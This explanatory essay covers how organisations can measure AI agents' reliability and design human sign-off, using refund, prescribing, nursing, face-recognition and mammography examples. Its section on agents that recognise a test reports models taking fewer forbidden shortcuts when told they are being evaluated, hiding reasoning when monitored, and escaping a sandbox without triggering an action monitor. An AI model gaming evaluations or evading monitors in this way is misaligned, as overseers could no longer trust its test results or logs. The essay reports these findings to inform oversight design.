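Utah's pilots count how often physicians disagree with the agent, not how often the agent is wrong. The two can differ a great deal. With catch rate d and false rejection rate f, the share of proposals on which an approver disagrees is

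p·d + (1 − p)·f

An agent's chance of passing a test of agreement depends partly on its reviewer, and a reviewer who misses mistakes makes the test easier to pass. If an agent never made a mistake but its reviewer refused 5% of sound renewals, the agent would have less than a 1% chance of meeting Legion's first standard. If another agent got 10% of renewals wrong, and its reviewer noticed one mistake in ten and never refused a sound renewal, they would disagree on only 1% of renewals and the agent would have about an 89% chance of passing.

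A second opinion doesn't fully solve this, and even carefully prepared answers can be wrong. τ-bench, a test of AI agents on simulated customer service tasks, includes 50 tasks for an airline. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found faults in 24 of them, such as incorrect answers or ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on only the other 26, the agents' scores rose significantly. The agents also looked less overconfident, because a faulty answer key counts confidence in a correct answer as overconfidence.

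A later fact that shows whether the agent decided correctly is better evidence than another opinion. For example, a shop can find out whether a parcel really went missing, and a clinic can check whether a patient's blood pressure stayed under control. Many decisions never get such a test, and for those the next best evidence comes from reviewers who decide the same case without seeing the agent's answer.

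Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts a correct answer as a failure if the agent reached it by invalid reasoning. This stricter standard would have exposed the fruit-fly agent's shortcut immediately, but it makes each case slower to check, because a reviewer has to read the steps as well as the result.

### Rare and serious errors

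A count of disagreements treats a 90-day renewal that should have been for 60 days like a renewal that causes a haemorrhage. One remedy is to weight errors by severity. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score from how often an agent breaks a rule and how bad the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

One scoring scheme gives a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks then scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. Most people would much prefer the first agent if its violations were $5 billing errors and the other's were leaks of medical records. The scale is too narrow for judging whether an agent is reliable enough, because it counts the worst violation only four times as much as the mildest.

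Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could otherwise look good on average. A separate limit for grave errors is sensible, but a short trial gives little evidence about whether an agent meets it.

Suppose a prescribing agent makes a life-threatening mistake once in 2,000 renewals. A trial of 1,250 renewals, the combined length of Legion's first two stages, has a 54% chance of including no such mistake. If the agent then handles 1,000 renewals a month and physicians check a random 10%, it will make about six of these mistakes in the following year, and there is a 55% chance that the physicians check none of them. Overall, there is nearly a 30% chance that neither the trial nor a year of sampling reveals the problem, though harm to patients may reveal it sooner.

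Engineers face the same difficulty with parts that seldom fail, so they use accelerated testing, which puts a part under unusual stress to make failures appear sooner. Pan and colleagues recommend adapting this method to AI, for example by feeding in altered requests or deliberate errors. If one renewal request in 500 comes from a patient who has just started a dangerous combination of drugs, a company would have to wait for 150,000 ordinary requests to see 300 such cases. It could write 300 itself in a few days. If the agent handled them all correctly, its error rate on requests like these would probably be below 1%. The result doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought to include, so random sampling is still necessary.

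### When past cases stop being a guide

The 3/n rule applies only if future cases resemble past ones. A refund agent with a clean record from the spring may face its first product recall in the autumn. Much smaller differences can also cause errors. Rabanser and colleagues found that some agents' success depended on how the user worded a request, although the same agents coped well with broken tools and rearranged data. An agent might handle "cancel my subscription" correctly but fail on "end my plan". A shop should therefore record how customers phrased their requests as well as what they were about.

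An update to the agent weakens the existing evidence of its reliability, and so can a change made outside the company. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence applies only to the exact configuration that produced it, including the agent's tools. If a supplier renames the fields in its stock database, the old evidence may no longer apply, even though the agent's model is the same.

A record of correct decisions is weaker evidence than its length suggests when errors would share a cause. Suppose a shop's agent has paid 1,000 refunds correctly, but they all relied on the same 50 clauses of a long returns policy. If the agent reads each clause either correctly every time or wrongly every time, the shop has only 50 separate observations. The agent could still misread up to about 6% of the clauses that haven't come up yet, and it would get every refund under a misread clause wrong. The shop would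 learn more from a few dozen refunds under new clauses than from another thousand under the same 50, which would not lower that 6% figure.

A list of incidents can't give an error rate, as Pan and colleagues point out, because it doesn't show how much the agent did. They suggest recording this in units such as hours of work or tool calls. The choice of unit can affect which agent looks safer. If two agents each fail once in 100 tasks, and the first takes 50 steps per task while the second takes two, they are equally reliable per task, but the second fails about 25 times as often per step.

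### How errors add up over a long task

If a task needs 50 steps and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result, an agent that completes each step correctly 99% of the time has a 0.99^50, or about 61%, chance of finishing the task correctly. To finish 95% of such tasks correctly, it would have to get 99.9% of its steps right.

This calculation can understate the agent's reliability. If the agent notices and repairs half its mistakes, the 61% rises to about 78%. Mistakes also tend to cluster. An agent that gets every step wrong in one task in a hundred and makes no mistakes in the rest still gets 99% of steps right, but it finishes 99% of tasks rather than 61%. The calculation can also overstate reliability, since a misreading at the start may make later mistakes more likely. It is therefore safer to measure reliability over whole tasks.

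Counting steps instead of tasks doesn't produce more evidence. Sixty tasks of 50 steps contain 3,000 steps, and if all of them are correct, the upper bound on errors per step is 0.1%. Over 50 steps, that allows a failure rate of about 5% per task. The shop would get the same 5% by dividing 3 by the 60 clean tasks.

A company that uses two agents may want to know how often both will miss a problem. Pan and colleagues warn against calculating this by multiplying the agents' error rates when both run on the same model, because experiments show that such agents often fail together.

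### Agents that recognise a test

Test results are useful only if the agent behaves the same way at work. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that this is getting harder to check because several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Some are weakening faster than its researchers anticipated, according to the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

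In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). According to the same account, OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told they were being monitored.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without behaving differently as a result, as cheema (2026) points out in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic reported that awareness of a test had affected a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts. But cheema complains that the company says little about the direction or size of the changes. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect.

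Another LessWrong author, peralice (2026), measured the effect in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* by giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. These were quick experiments on an artificial task, and peralice calls them tentative. Still, someone who announced the test to Fable 5.2 would have underestimated its shortcut rate by a factor of almost five.

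Records from real work have an advantage here, because the agent would be wrong to treat that work as a test. But an agent might still behave more carefully while people are reviewing everything it does. A company can reduce this risk by not mentioning the current stage of review in the agent's instructions. It can then compare error rates before and after the review becomes lighter. A rise could mean that the agent noticed the change, or that the cases became harder.

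A record can also be incomplete because an agent's misbehaviour went unnoticed. In an AISI experiment reported by 凤凰网, researchers told models to break out of a sandbox while software monitored only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI had turned off the model's safeguards, and the model refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Although the experiment measured what the model could do when told to, not what it tends to do, it is a reason to be cautious about a clean record that comes only from automated logs.

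### Using an agent's own confidence

A shop could make much better use of its approvers if its agent could identify the refunds it was likely to get wrong. The agent would handle the cases where its confidence was high and defer the others to a person. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 refunds, gives a confidence figure for each, and gets 20 wrong.

| Refunds the agent defers | Refunds it handles alone | Wrong refunds among those it handles alone |
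|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 (2.0%) |
| The 100 it is least sure of | 900 | 4 (0.4%) |
| The 400 it is least sure of | 600 | 1 (0.2%) |

An agent's coverage is the share of cases it handles alone. Here, giving up the first 10% of coverage removes most of the errors, and giving up another 30% removes only three more. If each review costs $3 and the approver catches half the errors, then with the refund shop's other costs, reviewing the 100 least certain refunds saves about $3,660, while reviewing all 1,000 saves only $1,510. Refusing those 100 refunds outright would save more by this calculation, but it would deny 84 customers money they are owed.

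Deferral may also help the approver catch a larger share of errors. People seem to miss more of them when they are rare, and about one in six of the 100 deferred refunds is wrong. But nobody reviews the four wrong refunds that the agent handled with high confidence instead of deferring.

An organisation has to report coverage, the share of cases the agent decides itself, along with the error rate. Pan and colleagues count an agent as behaving reliably when it notices that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a person. That is fair, but an agent that deferred every case would be perfect on this measure alone.

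Two properties determine whether a confidence figure is useful. Calibration means the figure matches the success rate, so an agent is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. To measure it, researchers group answers by reported confidence, find the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Discrimination means the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers often measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher figure than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. An agent that reports 98% confidence for every refund and gets 98% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help the shop choose which refunds to review.

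Agents have done badly on both. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 difficult programming tasks and had the same model estimate whether each finished solution was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
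| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Kaddour and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Barkan and others that also found every model it tested overconfident about coding tasks. These models are no longer the latest, and they failed most of the tasks. A refund agent that errs 2% of the time can't be overconfident by more than two percentage points on average, so the shop's main concern is discrimination, meaning how well the agent's confidence separates its right decisions from its wrong ones. The results on discrimination are discouraging, since all three models were close to chance.

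Seeing the finished code didn't clearly help the models predict whether it would work. All three separated successes from failures slightly better before any code existed, although the differences were small enough to be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution raises the model's confidence. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not find the name of a particular setting. Another run of the same model saw the finished code and estimated 82%, but the code failed. Asking the models to look for bugs made their estimates more realistic. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, this lowered confidence in good and bad solutions about equally, so the model was no better at telling them apart.

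Waiting until the agent is partway through a task isn't a reliable alternative. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that halfway through long tasks, agents were on average 77% confident of success, but only 31% of the tasks eventually succeeded. By the end their confidence had fallen to 65%, still about twice the success rate. A shop that relied on the agent's confidence to decide when to interrupt would catch few failing tasks early.

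An organisation can correct an agent's calibration using its own records. If outcomes the agent called 90% likely have happened 70% of the time, the organisation can read "90%" as 70%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends using agents' figures to rank cases, but not as probabilities until someone has adjusted them in this way. Kaddour and colleagues removed nearly all of GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error with such an adjustment. The adjustment can't improve discrimination, because it doesn't change how the cases rank.

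Training may improve both. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) describes rewarding a small agent when its stated confidence matched the outcome of the whole task. In recorded runs of simulated household, adventure-game and shopping tasks, discrimination rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. In live training on the household tasks, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent succeeded as often as before. These environments are simple, and an agent that has learned to judge its chances of success in them may not be able to do so for work such as assessing insurance claims.

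Rabanser and colleagues tested newer models than Kaddour and colleagues did, on different tasks, and found that calibration had improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination had improved in customer service but not in general research tasks, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. A company that wants to rely on its agent's confidence should therefore measure discrimination on its own cases. It also needs to keep checking a random sample of the confident decisions, because deferral doesn't catch the errors among them.

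### Measuring reliability apart from average success

Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time can need different supervision. Suppose one always succeeds at nine of ten equally common kinds of task and always fails at the tenth, while the other has a 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt at any task. If each attempts a randomly chosen task five times, the first succeeds all five times in 90% of cases, and the second in 59%. A company can limit sign-off to the kind of task the first agent fails at, but the second agent could fail on any task.

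Rabanser and colleagues measure this as consistency, by running each task several times. If p is the agent's success rate on a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Averaged over tasks, the first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64. A consistent agent also repeats its mistakes, so a high score isn't always good for the person who has to sign off. But once someone has found a mistake, they can expect the agent to make it again on the same task.

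Rabanser and colleagues use twelve measures to assess four properties: consistency, predictability (calibration and discrimination), safety, and robustness to changes in wording, tools and data formats. They ran 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on the 26 sound τ-bench tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work such as web research. Each model attempted each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

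Success rates rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and barely visible ones on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt the same task. The newest models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges or refunds were still the most common violation, which is probably the most useful finding for a shop with a refund agent.

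The evidence is limited because twenty-six tasks is a small sample, another AI model judged the violations, and stronger models have come out since. An agent that never fails would be perfectly consistent, but an organisation has to decide about sign-off before its agent gets close to that, and until then a rising average success rate doesn't show which failures remain.

Hsu and colleagues propose an Agent Reliability Profile for banks and other financial firms. The profile turns measurements like these into a claim that one particular agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. Testing can show any part of this claim to be false. For example, a profile might list an agent as able only to read customer records when its password also lets it change them.

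Hsu and colleagues report the results in a profile instead of combining them into one score. The profile contains "floors", minimum results that the agent must reach, and a firm can't issue the profile if the agent fails a safety floor, however good its average. The profile also records who gathered the evidence. At the lowest level, a bank only compiles its own documents and settings. At the next, it runs its own tests on the agent, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs the tests. The overall level is that of the weakest part, so thorough testing of an agent's actions can't make up for an untested claim about its controls.

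The proposal specifies how to report reliability more than how reliable an agent must be. A bank could set its floors too low and still produce a complete profile. But a regulator or customer could still see the floors, and so would learn more than Doctronic's patients could from a figure of 97% agreement.

### A statement of partial competence

An organisation that wants to let an agent act alone on some tasks can write down exactly what the evidence supports. This statement resembles a finding about a person's decision-making capacity, which covers one kind of decision at one time. *Judgment Preservation in Augmented Intelligence Systems* (Howarth, 2026) proposes that an institution state the kind of task, the context, the stakes, the actions it allows, the uses it excludes, the supporting evidence and what would trigger a new evaluation.

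For the refund agent, with invented figures, the statement could look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Refunds of up to $200 for parcels that customers report missing, and no other payments |
| Conditions | Courier records are available, the customer writes in English, and the money can go only to the original card |
| Version | The model, instructions, tools and returns policy in use since 1 March |
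| Sample | 1,500 refunds, drawn at random from March to May, which staff decided again without seeing the agent's answer; three were wrong, and the largest loss was $120 |
| Error bound | 0.5% with 95% confidence, or about 0.65% after allowing for staff who catch 80% of planted errors |
| Expiry | 30 November, or earlier if any part of the version changes or a monthly check of 200 refunds finds more than three errors |

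The monthly limit of three errors allows for chance variation. If the agent's true error rate were 0.65%, a monthly check of 200 refunds would find more than three errors only about once every 25 months.

If a wrong refund loses the shop at most $200 and the approver catches half the errors, sign-off is worth paying for only if the agent gets more than about 3.5% of refunds wrong. Based on its record, the agent's error rate is well below that, so the shop can stop approving these refunds in advance and rely on the monthly check. The same record would not be enough to drop sign-off for $5,000 refunds, even if the agent were just as accurate on them, because the error rate at which sign-off becomes worth paying for is then about 0.14%.

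## When approval by more than one person helps

One signature may not be enough for a shop that still requires sign-off on $5,000 refunds. Organisations use groups for three jobs. They may require several people to approve the same action, ask a second person to look only at disputed cases, or have a committee decide which actions need sign-off. The members of a disabled person's circle of support only advise, so they do none of these jobs.

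### What a second approver adds

Suppose two people review every refund independently, and either can veto a payment. Each catches 50% of the wrong refunds and mistakenly refuses 5% of the sound ones. A wrong refund gets through only if both miss it, which happens 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time, so the pair catches 75%. But the share of sound refunds refused also rises, from 5% to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

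Other voting rules strike a different balance.

| Rule | Wrong refunds stopped | Sound refunds refused |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 50% | 5% |
| Two approvers, either can veto | 75% | 9.75% |
| Two approvers, both must reject | 25% | 0.25% |
| Three approvers, any one can veto | 87.5% | 14.3% |
| Three approvers, a majority must reject | 50% | 0.7% |
| Three approvers, all must reject | 12.5% | 0.01% |

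Three approvers voting by majority catch no more errors here than one approver, but they refuse far fewer sound refunds. Majority voting raises the catch rate only if each person catches more than half the errors. Three people as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's trial, who caught 13.6%, would catch about 5% by majority vote.

Whether a second approver is worth paying for depends on how many errors the first one leaves. In a thousand refunds with 20 errors, the first approver passes 941, of which ten are wrong. That error rate, about 1.1%, is below the 1.4% at which such a review pays for itself. A second approver with a veto would save the shop $2,500 by catching five more errors, but would cost it about $2,800 in reviews and $470 from refusing sound refunds. The second review starts to pay for itself when a wrong refund costs more than about $660. If a wrong refund cost $5,000,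 the second review would save the shop a net $21,700 or so per thousand refunds.

Showing one approver more about each request may help as much as adding a second approver. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a short description of each request stopped 45% of the unsafe ones, in a median of 16 seconds. If two such people each had a veto and erred independently, together they would stop about 70% of unsafe requests and refuse about 16% of sound ones. One person with the fullest display stopped 76% of unsafe requests and refused 14% of sound ones, in 33 seconds.

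A second person can instead review only disputed cases, such as the refunds that the first approver refused. They can release sound refunds but can't catch wrong ones that the first approver let through. Second-physician review in Utah's Doctronic pilot had the same limit. The shop's second approver would have only 59 refunds in a thousand to read. With the same accuracy as the first, they would release about 47 of the 49 sound refunds, but also five of the ten wrong ones. That saves money only if wrongly refusing a refund costs more than about $58, almost six times the shop's figure. This arrangement works better when a wrongful refusal does real harm, and when the second person knows more than the first.

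### When approvers miss the same errors

The 75% figure assumes that the two approvers miss errors independently. Suppose that in 40% of wrong refunds, the file doesn't contain the fact that would reveal the error, and that each approver catches five in six of the rest. Each still catches 50% of all wrong refunds, but together they catch only about 58%, and no number of people reading the same file could catch more than 60%. Shared training can also lead approvers to miss the same errors, since two people who learned the same mistaken rule will both apply it.

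The second approver may also trust the first one's signature. If the second properly checks only one refund in five and approves the rest anyway, the pair catches 55% of bad refunds, compared with 50% for one careful approver. The first may relax too, because a colleague will check afterwards. If each person catches less than about 29%, the two together catch fewer than one careful approver would.

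Hospitals have long experience with approval by two people, because many require two nurses to check a child's medicine. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses. The nurses nearly always did the second check when the rules required it, but the first nurse had usually primed the second, for instance by passing on information. According to *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, only about 1% of these checks were fully independent. Errors were no less frequent or serious with primed checks than with a check by one nurse. Double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

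When nurses double-checked without having to, errors were rarer and less serious. They may have paid more attention because they had chosen to check, or the nurses who volunteered may have been more careful anyway. An observational study can't separate these explanations. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found too little evidence to say that two checks are better than one, and only three of the studies they reviewed reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. So there is little evidence that double-checking as hospitals practise it helps, and much less about checks that are independent.

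*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* recommends that the second nurse compare the dose with the original order before looking at the first nurse's verification. The shop could likewise show its second approver the customer's complaint and the order record, but not the first approver's verdict. Both approvers would still have read the agent's proposal, which may influence them both. To avoid that, one of them could decide the refund before seeing the agent's figure. This takes longer, so it makes sense mainly for the largest payments.

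### Pairing a person with an automated check

One might expect a person and a piece of software to miss different things. Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers lets us calculate this directly, because it reports the overlap between what people caught and what the software caught.

| | Dangerous commands |
|---|---|
| Stopped by both the tester and auto mode | 137 |
| Stopped only by auto mode | 800 |
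| Stopped only by the tester | 6 |
| Stopped by neither | 110 |

Letting the testers veto commands that auto mode allowed would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, instead of six. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

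If one command in a thousand is dangerous, people with this record would have to read about 175,000 commands to stop one that auto mode had missed. Even at five seconds each, that would take about 244 hours. They would also refuse some harmless commands, though the trial doesn't show how many.

Attentive experts could add much more. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If people caught dangerous commands at that rate, and their misses were independent of auto mode's, the two together would catch about 94%, and the number that got through would fall by nearly half. But the experts often doubted an AI rating without changing their own, and a veto helps only if approvers act on their doubts.

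The person's contribution also depends on what they know that the software doesn't. On Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests, auto mode stopped only 27 of the 91 unsafe actions it examined. If users who knew what they had meant caught half of the other 64, they and auto mode together would stop 65% of the unsafe actions, compared with 30% for auto mode alone.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates errors in the American food assistance programme, supports a similar point. In the simulation, the software can detect only some types of error, while ordinary human review can also find errors in cases the software didn't flag. Reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target when the software flagged every error it could detect. Adding ordinary review brought 25 to the target, even when the software flagged only 60% of those errors.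 These results depend on assumed rates, but they show why better software can't replace a reviewer who finds different errors.

A second AI model is cheaper than a second person, but it can miss many errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on errors planted in AI-generated code and analysis. Even combined, their reviews identified only 56.7% of the planted errors.

### Two-person rules for face recognition and payments

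European law requires two people to confirm an AI system's output in one narrow case, remote biometric identification, such as when software compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act (current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*), an organisation may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a wrong match in these settings could deprive someone of their liberty.

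The rule applies only from 2 December 2027 because the EU postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says a second person is needed because an incorrect match has serious consequences. It also says that both people may come from the same organisation and that one may be the system's operator, so they may share a manager, training and a screen. The word "separately" is therefore important, because a second officer who hears "it's him" before looking has been primed like the nurse.

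People need help matching unfamiliar faces. Their average accuracy in laboratory tests often falls between 60% and 90%, according to *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, trained facial examiners were right 69% of the time, while staff who reviewed the software's matches as part of their work were right 48% of the time, no better than students. A second reviewer like these staff may add little, so the Act's requirement that reviewers be competent may matter as much as its requirement that there be two of them.

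The best support for using a group comes from *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*. In that study, forensic laboratories' joint decisions on 20 difficult pairs of faces were more accurate than individuals' decisions. The laboratories had up to two months and could use their own tools and procedures, so the result doesn't show how much quick approval by a second person would add.

Requiring two confirmations also means rejecting more true matches. Suppose each reviewer is right about 70% of matches, whether the match is true or false, and the two err independently. Adding the second review cuts the share of false matches approved from 30% to 9%, but it also cuts the share of true matches approved from 70% to 49%. That tradeoff may work very well for a shop deciding whether to eject a suspected thief but poorly for police searching for a kidnapped child.

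Companies commonly require two people for large payments, with one employee preparing the payment and another releasing it. The main argument for this is that a dishonest employee who can't complete a payment alone needs an accomplice, even if the second approver is bad at spotting mistakes. The doubt about the nurses' checks also applies to using dual approval to catch honest mistakes. The refund figures support that use only for large sums, and only if both people actually check.

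Agents can weaken a two-person approval rule without anyone noticing. If a bookkeeper tells an agent to pay a supplier and then approves the agent's request, one person has both started and approved the payment. A company should therefore count the people who approve a payment, excluding whoever instructed the agent. Two approvers can also fall for the same forged invoice if they both rely on a file the agent supplied. One of them could check independently by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had.

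### Reserving the second reader for risky cases

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every scan. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software can decide which scans need a second radiologist. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to the standard two readings or to screening supported by AI.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the second arrangement in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. Scans that the software failed to score had the standard reading. Radiologists could see the scores, and on higher-risk scans they could first look without marks and then display marks around suspicious areas. They made the final decision on whether to recall a woman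 for more tests, and could refer hard cases to a meeting of two radiologists. The same sixteen radiologists read scans for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
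| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. But finding more cancers isn't automatically a benefit, because some would never have harmed the woman. Interval cancers are a more telling measure. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published in January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported that the rate was 12% lower with AI support. The difference could easily be chance, since the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, but the result met the trial's goal of showing that the rate was no more than 20% higher.

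Halving the readings apparently did no harm. The trial doesn't show that detection improved because the right scans went to a second reader, since the AI's marks also helped radiologists see what they might have overlooked. The trial took place in one country, with one AI product and mostly experienced readers.

The software in MASAI was a scoring system, not an agent, and it couldn't recall anyone or dismiss a scan. At least one radiologist looked at every scan. Radiologists also went against the software when they disagreed with it. Their instructions were to recall women in the very highest risk group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist plus AI detected about as many cancers as two radiologists, or more.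 Pairing a person with AI can work when the person is an expert looking for cancer, but a programmer clicking through prompts is doing a different job.

The refund shop should add a second approver where errors are concentrated. In the earlier example where the agent reports its confidence, the 100 refunds it was least sure of included 16 of the 20 errors. After one approver had caught half of those 16, about 9% of the refunds still awaiting payment in that group would be wrong. A second approver for only that group would save about $1,700, whereas a second approver for all thousand refunds would lose about $790. This saving depends on the agent's confidence being informative, which it barely was in Kaddour and colleagues' tests.

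### Who should set the threshold

The third use of a group is to decide which actions need sign-off. This matters more than any single approval, because setting the threshold means deciding whose losses count. The refund shop put the cost of refusing a sound refund at $10, which covers its own complaints and rework. If it also counted $90 for the customer's lost money and trouble, the error rate above which sign-off is worthwhile would rise from 1.4% to about 3.1%, and it would no longer be worth reviewing an agent that errs 2% of the time. Customers, who have not been consulted, might disagree with the $10 figure.

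In Utah, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the company agree on the stages of each pilot. After the Medical Licensing Board complained of being left out, the office formed a joint working group with it, the office's director, Zach Boyd, told Fierce Healthcare. That should let the board raise medical objections early enough to change the rules. But the office keeps the legal power to accept applications, so the board seems to have no veto.

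*The AI Medical Services Act*, a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American think tank, would move all oversight of clinical AI from existing medical boards to a new board of eleven members. The governor would appoint the members and could dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. One member would be a physician, one would represent the public, five would represent nursing, pharmacy, psychology, hospitals and ethics, and four would come from fields such as health technology and patient safety.

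The voting rules favour autonomy. With all eleven members present, six votes are enough for most decisions, but a rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do needs two-thirds of the board, or eight votes. Such a rule also needs written findings of a safety risk, backed by substantial evidence, and must be the least restrictive way to address it. If the board doesn't decide on an application in time, the company gets a provisional licence of up to 90 days once it swears that it meets the minimum requirements. This reverses the burden of proof that the American College of Physicians wanted.

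The think tank argues that waiting also harms patients who can't find a doctor, and that professions may use safety rules to protect their income. Requiring a supermajority to restrict a service does guard against self-interested votes. Suppose self-interest gave each member a 40% chance of voting to restrict a safe service. If they voted independently, a simple majority would restrict it about 25% of the time and a two-thirds majority only 3%. But the same rule makes dangerous services harder to restrict. If each member had a 60% chance of recognising one, a simple majority would restrict it 75% of the time and a two-thirds majority only 30%.

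The membership set by the bill already addresses much of the worry about self-interest. The clinical professions and hospitals hold five of the eleven seats, so they can't win a vote alone when everyone attends. Members whom the governor can remove at will are less independent than the calculation assumes, whichever way the governor leans.

Patients bear the risk in this design but have little say in it. The bill gives them other protections, including a duty on the company to act in their interest and a right to know that an AI is treating them. But it limits what they can recover for pain and suffering during the provisional period, and its notice for supervised services warns that a human review may cost extra. Patients can decline the service but can't change these terms.

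One public member is unlikely to represent every patient. Someone whose blood pressure pills will run out before the next free appointment is harmed most by too much sign-off, while someone on a blood thinner may be harmed most by too little. A board could give both kinds of patients a vote when it decides whether a group of drugs should leave the supervised stage. It could also show them separate estimates of the harm from wrongful renewals and from wrongful refusals.
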